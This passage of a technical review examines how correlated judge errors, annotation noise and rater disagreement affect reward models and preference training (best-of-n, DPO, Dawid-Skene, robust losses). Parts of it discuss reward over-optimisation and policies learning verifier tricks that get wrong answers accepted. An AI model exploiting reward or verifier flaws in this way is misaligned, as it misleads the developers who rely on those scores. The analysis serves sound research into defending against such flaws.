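The first four rows come from Kohli and the last from Scarinci and colleagues. Correlation can't fully explain the difference between them, because the two panels had similar effective numbers of judges. The reference labels for the product descriptions also weren't independent of the panel. The researchers generated each description to fit an intended label, and accepted that label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the items. An audit suggests that about 2% of all the final labels are wrong as a result, and each of these counts as a success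 for the panel. The panel's real lead over its best member could therefore be well below three points.

Comparing a panel with its best member is also a little unfair, because a developer needs correct answers to find out which member is best. On the first set of sentence pairs, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the majority vote gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. A panel is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't test the judges, but one who can should check whether the panel is worth its cost.

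More elaborate voting rules recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. Weights based on the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on the task of choosing explanations.

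### Shared and individual error

Yes-or-no votes are simpler than the scores that developers use in training. Afrin and Shihab extend the analysis to scores by splitting each judge's error in two:

score from judge j = q + c + uⱼ

Here q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all the judges share on that response, and uⱼ is judge j's individual error. If the parts vary independently, then for J judges

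- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges shrinks the individual part of the panel's average error towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.391 is shared, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.391. The average of nine judges then has an error variance of 0.391 + 0.609/9, or about 0.459. This equals 1/2.18, which matches the formula for the effective number of judges. About 85% of the remaining variance comes from shared error, which doesn't show up as disagreement because disagreement depends only on the individual part.

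This explains why a penalty for disagreement can work well in one experiment and fail in another. It targets only the individual part.

The proof that no analysis of the scores can find the shared part is short. Take any amount h that varies from response to response, add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error. Each judge's score becomes

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ

which equals the original score. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 6 and have a feature that makes all five overrate it by 2. The judges report identical scores in both cases, so any statistic based only on those scores is identical too. Only outside evidence or a further assumption could tell the two cases apart.

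In best-of-n, the damage comes from shared errors that favour some responses to a prompt over others.

### How search exploits what is left

Picking the highest-scoring of K candidates favours those that the panel happens to overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the expected overstatement, meaning how far the winner's average score exceeds its true quality. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For any positive number t, the expected largest error among K candidates is at most

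(log K)/t + tv/2

The first term reflects the number of chances to find a large error, and the second reflects how widely errors vary. Choosing t to make the sum as small as possible gives the bound

√(2v log K)

For K = 32, with one judge's typical error (its standard deviation) as the unit, the bound works out as follows:

| Panel | v | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.63 |
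| Nine judges worth 2.18 | 0.459 | 1.78 |
| Unlimited judges, same correlation | 0.391 | 1.65 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.111 | 0.88 |

This calculation uses Kohli's correlation of yes-or-no errors for illustration, and errors in scores could be more or less correlated. The bound is also loose, since the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors.

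The bound does show how far extra judges can offset a larger search. A panel equivalent to J_eff independent judges has the same bound with K candidates as a single judge has with K^(1/J_eff). The nine correlated judges would thus let a developer search 32 candidates with the protection a single judge gives on about 5. This is useful, but it takes nine times as many judgements per candidate. If the nine judges were independent, 32 candidates would be equivalent to fewer than 2 with a single judge.

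The bound is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. The proof requires the errors to keep a mean of zero and the same limit on their spread, even when earlier scores influence which candidates come next. This condition can fail because training moves the policy towards kinds of response that the judges overrate. The bound is therefore best read as a result about best-of-n, and exposure to over-optimisation could be much larger under PPO.

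### A test on mathematics problems

Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models on GSM8K, where they could check the final answers exactly. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models from three families scored them. The researchers tried every subset of the five and held out 120 problems for the final test.

Using all five reward models instead of one raised the average quality of the chosen solution by 0.028, where a correct solution counts as 1. This is equivalent to solving between three and four more problems out of 120. Overstatement fell by 0.107. The ensemble therefore did more to reduce inflated scores than to find correct solutions, which would be expected if averaging mostly removed individual errors that had little effect on which solution was chosen.

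No weighting rule clearly beat the plain mean, which chose a correct solution to 12 of the 120 problems. Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and weighting by the error correlations each got 13. A method designed to model the shared error got 11, and the reward model that had looked best beforehand got 9. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have chosen a correct solution.

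The test supports the claim that an ensemble reduces inflated scores, but it gives little evidence about which rule is best. The generator solves only 3% of items, so the comparison between rules depends on one or two problems and could easily miss a real difference. The reward models were also fairly small and had to judge arithmetic, which a stronger judge would handle far better. Coste and colleagues found the largest differences between rules under PPO, which this test didn't use.

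### What a biased average converges to

The search bound doesn't cover a policy fully optimised against an ensemble's mean reward with a KL penalty. For that case, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a 1/√n rate at which the policy approaches the best achievable result if the reward models are unbiased. If they are biased, the policy instead approaches the optimum for the biased reward at that rate.

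As in the earlier calculation about lists, overrating a response by δ multiplies its odds by an extra e^(δ/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If β = 0.1 and a single reward model overrates a response by 0.3, this factor is e³, or about 20. If nine independent models reduce a typical error by a factor of three, to 0.1, the factor falls to about 2.7. If all nine share the full error of 0.3, it stays at about 20.

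The 1/√n rate is also little help in working out how many unbiased models a developer needs, because it is multiplied by a constant that can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest reward in absolute value. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about five billion. The constant is presumably far smaller in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule out one this large. The theorem is a reason to expect ensembles to help when errors are independent, but how much they help has to be measured in experiments.

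### Checks from outside the panel

The most direct remedy for shared error is a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judges. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. Such a verifier can reveal an error even when every judge scores the wrong solution highly. A developer can use the verifier as the reward itself, or use it to find which features the panel overrates and correct the panel before applying it to tasks that have no verifier. The correction would only cover biases that also appear in the checkable tasks. A bias towards confident wording probably would appear there, but a bias towards flattering personal advice might not.

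A second AI judge or reward model is a much weaker check. Afrin and Shihab show that a developer who measures the panel's errors against a noisy outside judge can't tell that judge's noise from an error shared by the whole panel. In one of their tests, four reward models appeared to be worth only about 1.5 independent ones, but they were measured against another reward model, so the true number may be higher. Two outside measurements solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, because the noise then cancels when the developer combines them. An exact verifier and a separate judge might meet that condition, but two similar language models probably wouldn't.

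Outside judges also seem least reliable where verifiers are unavailable. Scores from two reward models that Afrin and Shihab kept out of the ensemble had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

Even with a verifier, proving that the remaining error is small takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error from 80 pairs of maths solutions. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the guarantee was useless. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs. By contrast, a few dozen examples can be enough to reveal a large shared fault, such as a panel accepting invented citations.

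The checks also have to include answers that the panel approves, because sending only disagreements to an expert finds individual errors but misses shared ones. For panels that judge factual claims from memory, *JuryProbe* (2026) identifies cases where the panel's acceptance is risky because the judges tend to miss the same false claims, and sends those to be checked against evidence. Scarinci and colleagues used a simpler approach. They reviewed every item on which the panel contradicted the intended label, and had an expert audit 400 on which it agreed. The expert overturned 12 of the 300 on which at least one judge had dissented and none of the 100 unanimous ones. Unanimity was thus a much better sign of a correct verdict on these fairly clear-cut questions than on Kohli's sentence pairs, and a developer would need a similar audit to know which case applies.

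People can serve as the outside check when no program can, but they help only to the extent that their errors differ from those of AI systems. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the sentence pairs would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labellers, about twice the figure for the AI panel. The comparison favours people because the official answers were those chosen by the human majority, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct.

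Verifiers have faults, such as accepting a wrong answer because it matches the expected format. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines how these faults play out when a policy trains on a verifier's verdicts. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. Training tends to amplify a trick that gets wrong answers accepted on many prompts and suppress one that works on only a few. The paper therefore recommends checking whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives across many prompts.

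## Weighting raters by reliability and correcting for wrong labels

Ensembles and panels combine scores from models that have already learned from flawed ratings, but a developer can also try to deal with the mistakes before that point. If several people rated each comparison, the developer can use the pattern of agreement between them to identify the reliable raters and give them more weight. If only one person rated each comparison, the developer can adjust the training loss for the share of labels that are probably wrong.

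Both approaches directly target the gap between the learned score and real quality that annotation errors cause, and both work well against random errors. However, most tests use simulated errors, and none tracks both the learned score and real quality as optimisation increases, so the evidence that these methods reduce over-optimisation is indirect.

### Why a majority vote can waste a good rater

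Suppose three raters compare responses A and B, and they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right 32.4% of the time, the strong rater and exactly one weak rater are right 43.2% of the time, and only the two weak raters are right 3.6% of the time. The majority vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the strong rater's labels alone.

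When the raters' accuracies are known, we can use them to improve on majority vote. Suppose the strong rater picks A and both weak raters pick B, so B wins the vote. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds are now 4 to 1 that A is better.

This amounts to giving each rater a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy. The strong rater's weight is 2.20 and each weak rater's is 0.41, so six weak raters would have to agree to outweigh the strong one. With only two, the weighted vote always follows the strong rater and is right 90% of the time. The weak raters still affect how confident the developer should be in the chosen label, which has a 95% chance of being right when both agree with the strong rater and an 80% chance when both disagree.

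### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A developer rarely knows the raters' accuracies, and measuring them seems to require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer is unavailable. Their method alternates between two estimates:

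1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item, starting from something simple such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those probabilities as a provisional answer key, and use it to estimate each rater's error rates.

The new error rates give better labels, which give better error rates, and this repeats until the estimates stop changing. This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

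Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure". With many items rated by the three people above, the majority label matches the strong rater 82% of the time and each weak rater 76% of the time, so their first estimated accuracies are close. When the weak raters outvote the strong one, these estimates imply a 31% chance that the strong rater is right. That is too low, but high enough to widen the gap between the estimated accuracies in the next round. By the sixth round the chance passes 50%, and the estimated accuracies then move towards 90% for the strong rater and 60% for the weak ones.

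The method works because reliable raters agree with other people more often. Let s = 2a − 1, so that guessing gives s = 0 and perfect accuracy gives s = 1. If two raters err independently and agree on a share c of the items, then

2c − 1 = s₁ × s₂

In the example, the strong rater agrees with each weak rater 58% of the time, which gives a product of 0.16. The weak raters agree with each other 52% of the time, which gives 0.04. The strong rater's s is therefore √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Two raters wouldn't be enough, because two accuracies can't be worked out from one agreement rate.

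*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the general condition for estimating raters' accuracies from yes-or-no labels. Three or more informative raters are enough if their answers are independent given the true label, although EM can miss the best solution. The developer must also assume that the raters are right more often than not, since accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 60% and 60%.

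Dawid and Skene's full model has a confusion matrix for each rater, which records how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. This can capture a habit as well as an overall accuracy. Take a rater who tends to choose whichever response comes first, which here is A:

| | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 90% | 10% |
| B is better | 60% | 40% |

A vote for A from this rater multiplies the odds for A by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while a vote for B multiplies the odds for B by 0.4/0.1 = 4. A single accuracy figure of 65% would hide this difference.

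The model assumes that every item has one true label, so it treats legitimate minority views as a sign of incompetence, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out.

### RGPO: reliability estimates in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to language-model training. The paper's method, RGPO, allows three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. It then drops the comparisons whose most likely label is a tie and trains the policy on the rest, usually with DPO.

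RGPO also gives each comparison a weight according to how far the raters agreed. It takes each rater's average accuracy across the three labels as a reliability score, adds up the scores on each side, and calculates

consistency s = 1 − entropy of the weighted vote

training weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The consistency is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With λ = 1, these give training weights of 0.88 and 0.50, so contested comparisons still count more than half as much as unanimous ones.

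RGPO calculates this weight from the raw reliability scores rather than their log odds, which seems like a flaw. In the three-rater example, the strong rater's vote for A would count 0.9 against a combined 1.2 for B. RGPO would correctly label A as better, but its consistency measure would show a nearly even split leaning towards B. A weight based on the 80% probability that A is better would be more coherent.

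The experiments used real ratings from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons and 227 identified raters. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the six positions in its list of ratings as if each were one person. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies and scored them on two automated benchmarks. The table shows win rates for Llama 3 trained on MultiPref with DPO:

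| Treatment of the ratings | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident comparisons removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Consistency weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from estimating rater reliability, and the consistency weights help only when combined with those estimates. Some of the benefit probably comes from discarding doubtful comparisons. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally. Simply removing the comparisons raters felt least confident about gave about half of the gain on Arena-Hard, but a much smaller share of the length-adjusted gain.

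Across both datasets, two base models and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, and Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the improvements as statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. On HelpSteer2, SimPO with equal votes lowered Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. RGPO raised this to 25.6%, reversing about two thirds of the drop. The gain probably comes from filtering out ambiguous comparisons. It can't come from knowing individual raters, since the dataset doesn't identify them.

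This is also the closest the study comes to showing over-optimisation. The researchers trained real policies but report final scores rather than a curve of quality against optimisation strength. SimPO's collapse could therefore be due to over-optimisation on bad labels or to poor training settings.

Reliability estimates also need enough ratings per person. Most MultiPref raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had rated very few comparisons. A developer who gives these raters less weight is responding to a lack of data as much as to poor work.

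### Reversing a rater who is consistently wrong

A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse the labels. This could happen if someone misread the rating scale. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α for each expert together with a shared reward model R:

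chance that the expert prefers i to j = sigmoid( α × (R(i) − R(j)) )

If the true reward gap is 2.20, an expert with α = 1 picks the better option 90% of the time, one with α = 0 picks at random, and one with α = −1 picks the worse option 90% of the time. Training raises an expert's α when their choices match the current reward model and lowers α when their choices contradict the model. A negative α turns the expert's choices into evidence for the opposite preference.

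Unlike the Dawid-Skene method, this method doesn't need several ratings of the same item. Each expert can rate different pairs, because the shared reward model connects their ratings. The developer only has to know which expert rated each pair.

Reversing the signs of all the trust values and the reward model together leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data can't show whether most experts are right and a few wrong, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every expert and a reward model that scores everything zero, so that the larger group determines the direction of the first updates. In simulations with ten experts, the method recovered the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered consistently wrong ones, and did no better than chance when the numbers were equal. With three wrong experts and one reliable one, it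 learned the reversed reward in all 200 runs.

The researchers then used simulated experts to train policies for simulated robots, not language models. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target. With three reliable experts and one consistently wrong one, the policy succeeded about 85% of the time. The best competing method succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE, the standard method the researchers built on, almost never succeeded. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. The advantage over other methods was smaller when the fourth expert guessed at random, because random labels contain no information to recover.

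A consistently wrong expert can provide more information than a random one. In a walking task with two reliable experts, three random ones and only 500 comparisons, the policy reached a return of 263. Replacing one random expert with a consistently wrong one raised the return to 533. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and each setting had only five runs.

In another test on the walking task, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trust values with a version of Dawid and Skene's model that estimates each expert's chance of reporting the correct preference. With this model, the return levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for their own method, and dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training. The drop looks like over-optimisation, but the paper reports only the true return, so we can't tell whether the learned reward kept rising as the true return fell. The experts also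 kept rating new behaviour throughout training, which corrects some of the errors that a fixed reward model would keep.

It isn't clear how often this matters for language models. Few raters are likely to be wrong about everything, and a single trust value can't describe a rater who is reliable on writing but not on medicine. Reversing ratings also carries a risk that ignoring them doesn't, because the ratings of someone with a legitimate minority view would count as evidence against that view.

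### One rating per item and a known flip rate

Many preference datasets have one label per comparison and no rater identities, so agreement between raters can't be measured. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows how to correct the loss instead, assuming that a known share ε of the labels is flipped at random.

DPO treats β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward of response y and trains the policy with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between two such rewards. Let g be the reward of the response recorded as better minus the reward of the other. The ordinary loss is

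L(g) = −log sigmoid(g)

and the loss for the reversed label is L(−g). The aim is to find a combination

c₁ L(g) + c₂ L(−g)

whose average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. For the average to work out, the correct label's loss must end up with a total coefficient of 1 and the wrong label's with 0:

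(1 − ε) c₁ + ε c₂ = 1

ε c₁ + (1 − ε) c₂ = 0

Solving these equations gives the robust loss:

[ (1 − ε) L(g) − ε L(−g) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a quarter of the labels flip and the policy favours the truly better response by 2.20. The ordinary loss is 0.11 on the correct label and 2.30 on the wrong one. The robust loss is 1.5 × 0.11 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.99 on the correct label and 1.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.11 = 3.40 on the wrong one. Averaged over three correct labels and one wrong one, the robust loss is 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

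The formula also has a simpler form. Since L(−g) = L(g) + g, the robust loss equals

L(g) − g × ε/(1 − 2ε)

The correction adds a constant push towards every recorded label, right or wrong. This helps on average because right labels outnumber wrong ones, and it restores the large reward gaps that random label flips shrink.

The push grows without limit as the flip rate approaches one half:

| Flip rate | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reversed label | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
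|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 1.50 | −0.50 | 4 times |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.50 | −4.50 | 100 times |
| 49% | 25.50 | −24.50 | 2,500 times |

When the flip rate ε is one half, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Just below one half, the loss is the small difference between two large terms, so chance patterns in the labels easily outweigh the signal. The correction removes the bias from random flips but can't recover the information lost to them. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of labels needed grows with the square of that factor.

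The same formula can help a developer decide whether to pay for repeated ratings. If every rater errs independently 25% of the time, a majority of three errs 15.6% of the time. By the formula, one majority label is worth about 1.9 single labels but costs three ratings. If the raters are equally good, the developer should therefore usually spend the money on new comparisons. Repeated ratings are more valuable for finding out which raters are good. A sensible compromise is to have raters overlap on a small subset of comparisons, estimate each rater's flip rate there, and use it in the robust loss for the rest.

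Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continued the openings of reviews, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the results were. With 40% of 10,000 training labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached a true reward of 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400, and recovered to 0.88 by 1,000. Robust DPO stayed at 0.99 throughout, matching DPO trained on clean labels.

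The correction also works when training a separate reward model, which is closer to the usual RLHF set-up. In that setting, PPO reached a true reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the robust loss, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the correction delays over-optimisation. The DPO test tracks true quality during training but not the learned score, and the PPO test reports only the final result. The task was also easy enough that robust DPO reached the same ceiling as training on clean labels.

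### Misjudging the flip rate

The proof assumes a known flip rate, but a developer has to estimate it. Suppose the rater population would truly prefer the better response with probability p, so that flips change the recorded probability to q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With unlimited data and an assumed flip rate e, minimising the robust loss leads to an estimated preference of

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the true flip rate is 25%, this gives:

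| Assumed flip rate | Estimate when the true preference is 0.60 | Estimate when the true preference is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 35% | 0.67 | No solution (1.17) |

It is safer to underestimate the rate of wrong labels than to overestimate it. An underestimate leaves some of the shrinkage in reward differences uncorrected, which is fairly harmless, but an overestimate exaggerates the differences. Once the estimated preference probability reaches 1, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so training can push the gap towards infinity. This happens first in the clearest comparisons.

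Even with the right flip rate, training can go wrong if the model memorises individual labels. On any single comparison, the robust loss falls without limit as g grows, whereas the ordinary loss can't go below zero. A large model could therefore keep widening the gap on every label, including the wrong ones. Early stopping would help, as would a limit on the size of the rewards, which the proof assumes.

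On real dialogue comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and got the best accuracy with 10%. Since that was the lowest rate they tried, the best value could be lower. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, robust DPO then improved the win rate over the starting policy by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. They compared only finished policies and did not take measurements at increasing optimisation strength.

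Another way to estimate the rate is to ask raters the same question twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models raters who judge some comparisons carefully and guess on the others. Someone who guesses half the time produces the same labels, on average, as a careful rater whose labels are flipped 25% of the time. On a comparison where careful raters would pick the better response 90% of the time, two independent answers agree 82% of the time if the rater never guesses and 58% if the rater guesses half the time. A repeat test doesn't penalise unusual preferences, but it also can't detect a mistake that the rater makes every time.

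### When some comparisons are harder to rate

A single flip rate is unrealistic because raters make more mistakes on difficult comparisons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors that depend on the content. Their simulation calculated each label's flip probability from features such as length and reversed every label above 0.8, so certain kinds of comparison were always mislabelled.

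With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses, robust DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO when 10% or 20% of labels were flipped, but less accurate when 40% were. Its accuracy on clean test comparisons fell from 70.1% without added flips to 47.7% with 40% flipped, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO at that level. The formula would predict this drop, since its extra push towards recorded labels strengthens the mistake if a whole group of comparisons has reversed labels.

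Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison while it trains the policy. When that probability exceeds one half, the method can learn from the reversed label. Its accuracy was still 70.8% with 40% of labels flipped. But the test favoured it, because the simulation used response length to create the flips and the method used length to estimate them. Real raters' mistakes may not follow this pattern. The study measured accuracy and the win rates of finished policies, but not how quality changed under stronger optimisation.

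Noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate item-by-item flip rates. If 70% of the labels on a certain kind of response are positive, perhaps 70% should be, or perhaps 90% should be and a quarter of the labels were flipped. The noisy labels look the same in both cases, so the developer needs other information.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, get this information from a small set of clean labels. Their method works with labels on single responses (good or bad) rather than comparisons. For each response, it estimates a probability μ that a good response gets a bad label and a probability ν that a bad response gets a good label. It then corrects the recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

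corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad label becomes −0.14. A truly good response gets a good label 80% of the time, so its corrected labels average exactly 1, while those of a truly bad response average 0.

CleanRM estimates μ and ν by comparing the corrected labels with clean labels on similar responses. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here the distance between two responses depends on how different they are and how far apart their labels are. The method adjusts μ and ν until the total distance is small, then trains the reward model with a two-rate version of the robust loss.

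In each of three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied by response. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Of the 20 competing methods, TrainRef (in the table) was the strongest on all three datasets. It also used the clean labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
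|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for every response | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate flip rates clearly helped, since a single rate gave between a quarter and just over half of CleanRM's improvement. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was much smaller, and several competing methods had a lower average absolute error. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or roughly 3% of the training data.

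The researchers also trained policies against the reward models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy had a safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, of 0.665 without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. Better reward models therefore led to better policies. But as with RGPO, these scores are for finished policies, so we don't know whether CleanRM would allow safer optimisation at larger KL distances or only improve quality at this one setting.

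The result also depends on the clean labels being accurate. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from expert audits or repeated ratings, but the correction would treat any mistake the experts share with ordinary raters as a correct label.

### Do raters err independently?

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, majority votes helped about as much as they would if errors were independent, but that result is an average over many raters, so a few who share a rating habit could still badly distort the labels.

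Suppose the two weak raters in the earlier example both tend to choose the longer response. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree on 70% of comparisons instead of 52%. The method treats the extra agreement as evidence of reliability. It uses the agreement formula to estimate that the weak raters are right 82% of the time and the strong rater only 63%. It therefore follows the weak raters whenever they agree, and its labels are right 72% of the time, which is no better than a majority vote of the three raters and much worse than the strong rater alone.

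The method starts favouring the weak raters once they agree with one another on more than about 54.3% of comparisons, which corresponds to an error correlation of only 0.05. The AI judges in Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.39. The result should be less fragile with more raters, but raters who share a habit can still look like experts.

Raters' errors can also be correlated without any shared habit, because some comparisons are hard. Suppose raters err independently on any given comparison, 5% of the time on easy ones and 45% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, their overall error rate is 25%. A majority of three raters is then right only 78% of the time, compared with 84% if every comparison had the same 25% error rate. The Dawid-Skene method would estimate each rater's accuracy at 82% instead of 75%, and so be overconfident in its labels.

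A later model called GLAD allows for this by estimating how easy each item is. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, the chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. Modelling easiness this way accounts for items that are hard for everyone, but not for errors that two raters share because they both prefer long answers or lack the same expertise.

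With only three raters, there is often no way to detect such a pair from their agreement rates. The method can choose three accuracies to fit three agreement rates exactly, even when the assumption is false. Four raters provide six agreement rates for only four accuracies, which makes a test possible. If errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate whichever response is better, then

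(2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₃₄ − 1) = (2c₁₃ − 1)(2c₂₄ − 1)

where c₁₂ is how often raters 1 and 2 agree, and so on. Add a fourth rater who is right 80% of the time, and number the two weak raters 1 and 2, the strong rater 3 and the new rater 4. With independent errors, both sides equal 0.019. If the weak raters agree on 70% of comparisons because of their shared preference for length, the left side rises to 0.192 while the right side stays the same.

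A developer could run this check on any four people who rated enough of the same comparisons, then give raters who share a habit less than one vote each. The check can reveal errors that some raters share more than others do, but it can still miss mistakes common to all raters.

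## When raters disagree for good reasons: teaching reward models to represent disagreement

Reliability weights and flip-rate corrections assume that each comparison has one right answer and that a dissenting rater has missed it. Huang and colleagues made that assumption when they used Dawid and Skene's method to infer true labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the individual ratings in the same two datasets and concluded that most disagreements come from differences in taste or interpretation. They also found that standard reward models favour one response almost as strongly when raters are split as when they agree.

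### What the raters disagreed about

In MultiPref, four raters judged each comparison and said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of two points or more as a significant preference. They called a comparison divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out comparisons with high disagreement.

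Three of the researchers then classified the causes of disagreement in 50 divided comparisons from each dataset. A comparison could have more than one cause, and these were some of the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
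| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and a careful rater could prefer either. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a database server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

With only 50 comparisons per dataset, a figure of 24% could be off by about 12 points either way, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. Some raters may also have chosen the longer response because they didn't check it, so a difference in length doesn't prove that they weighed length deliberately. Still, random error can't explain all the disagreements when so many involve an obvious difference in style.

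Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons per dataset. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a comparison was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they were divided. Where raters significantly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, only 15% smaller than where they agreed.

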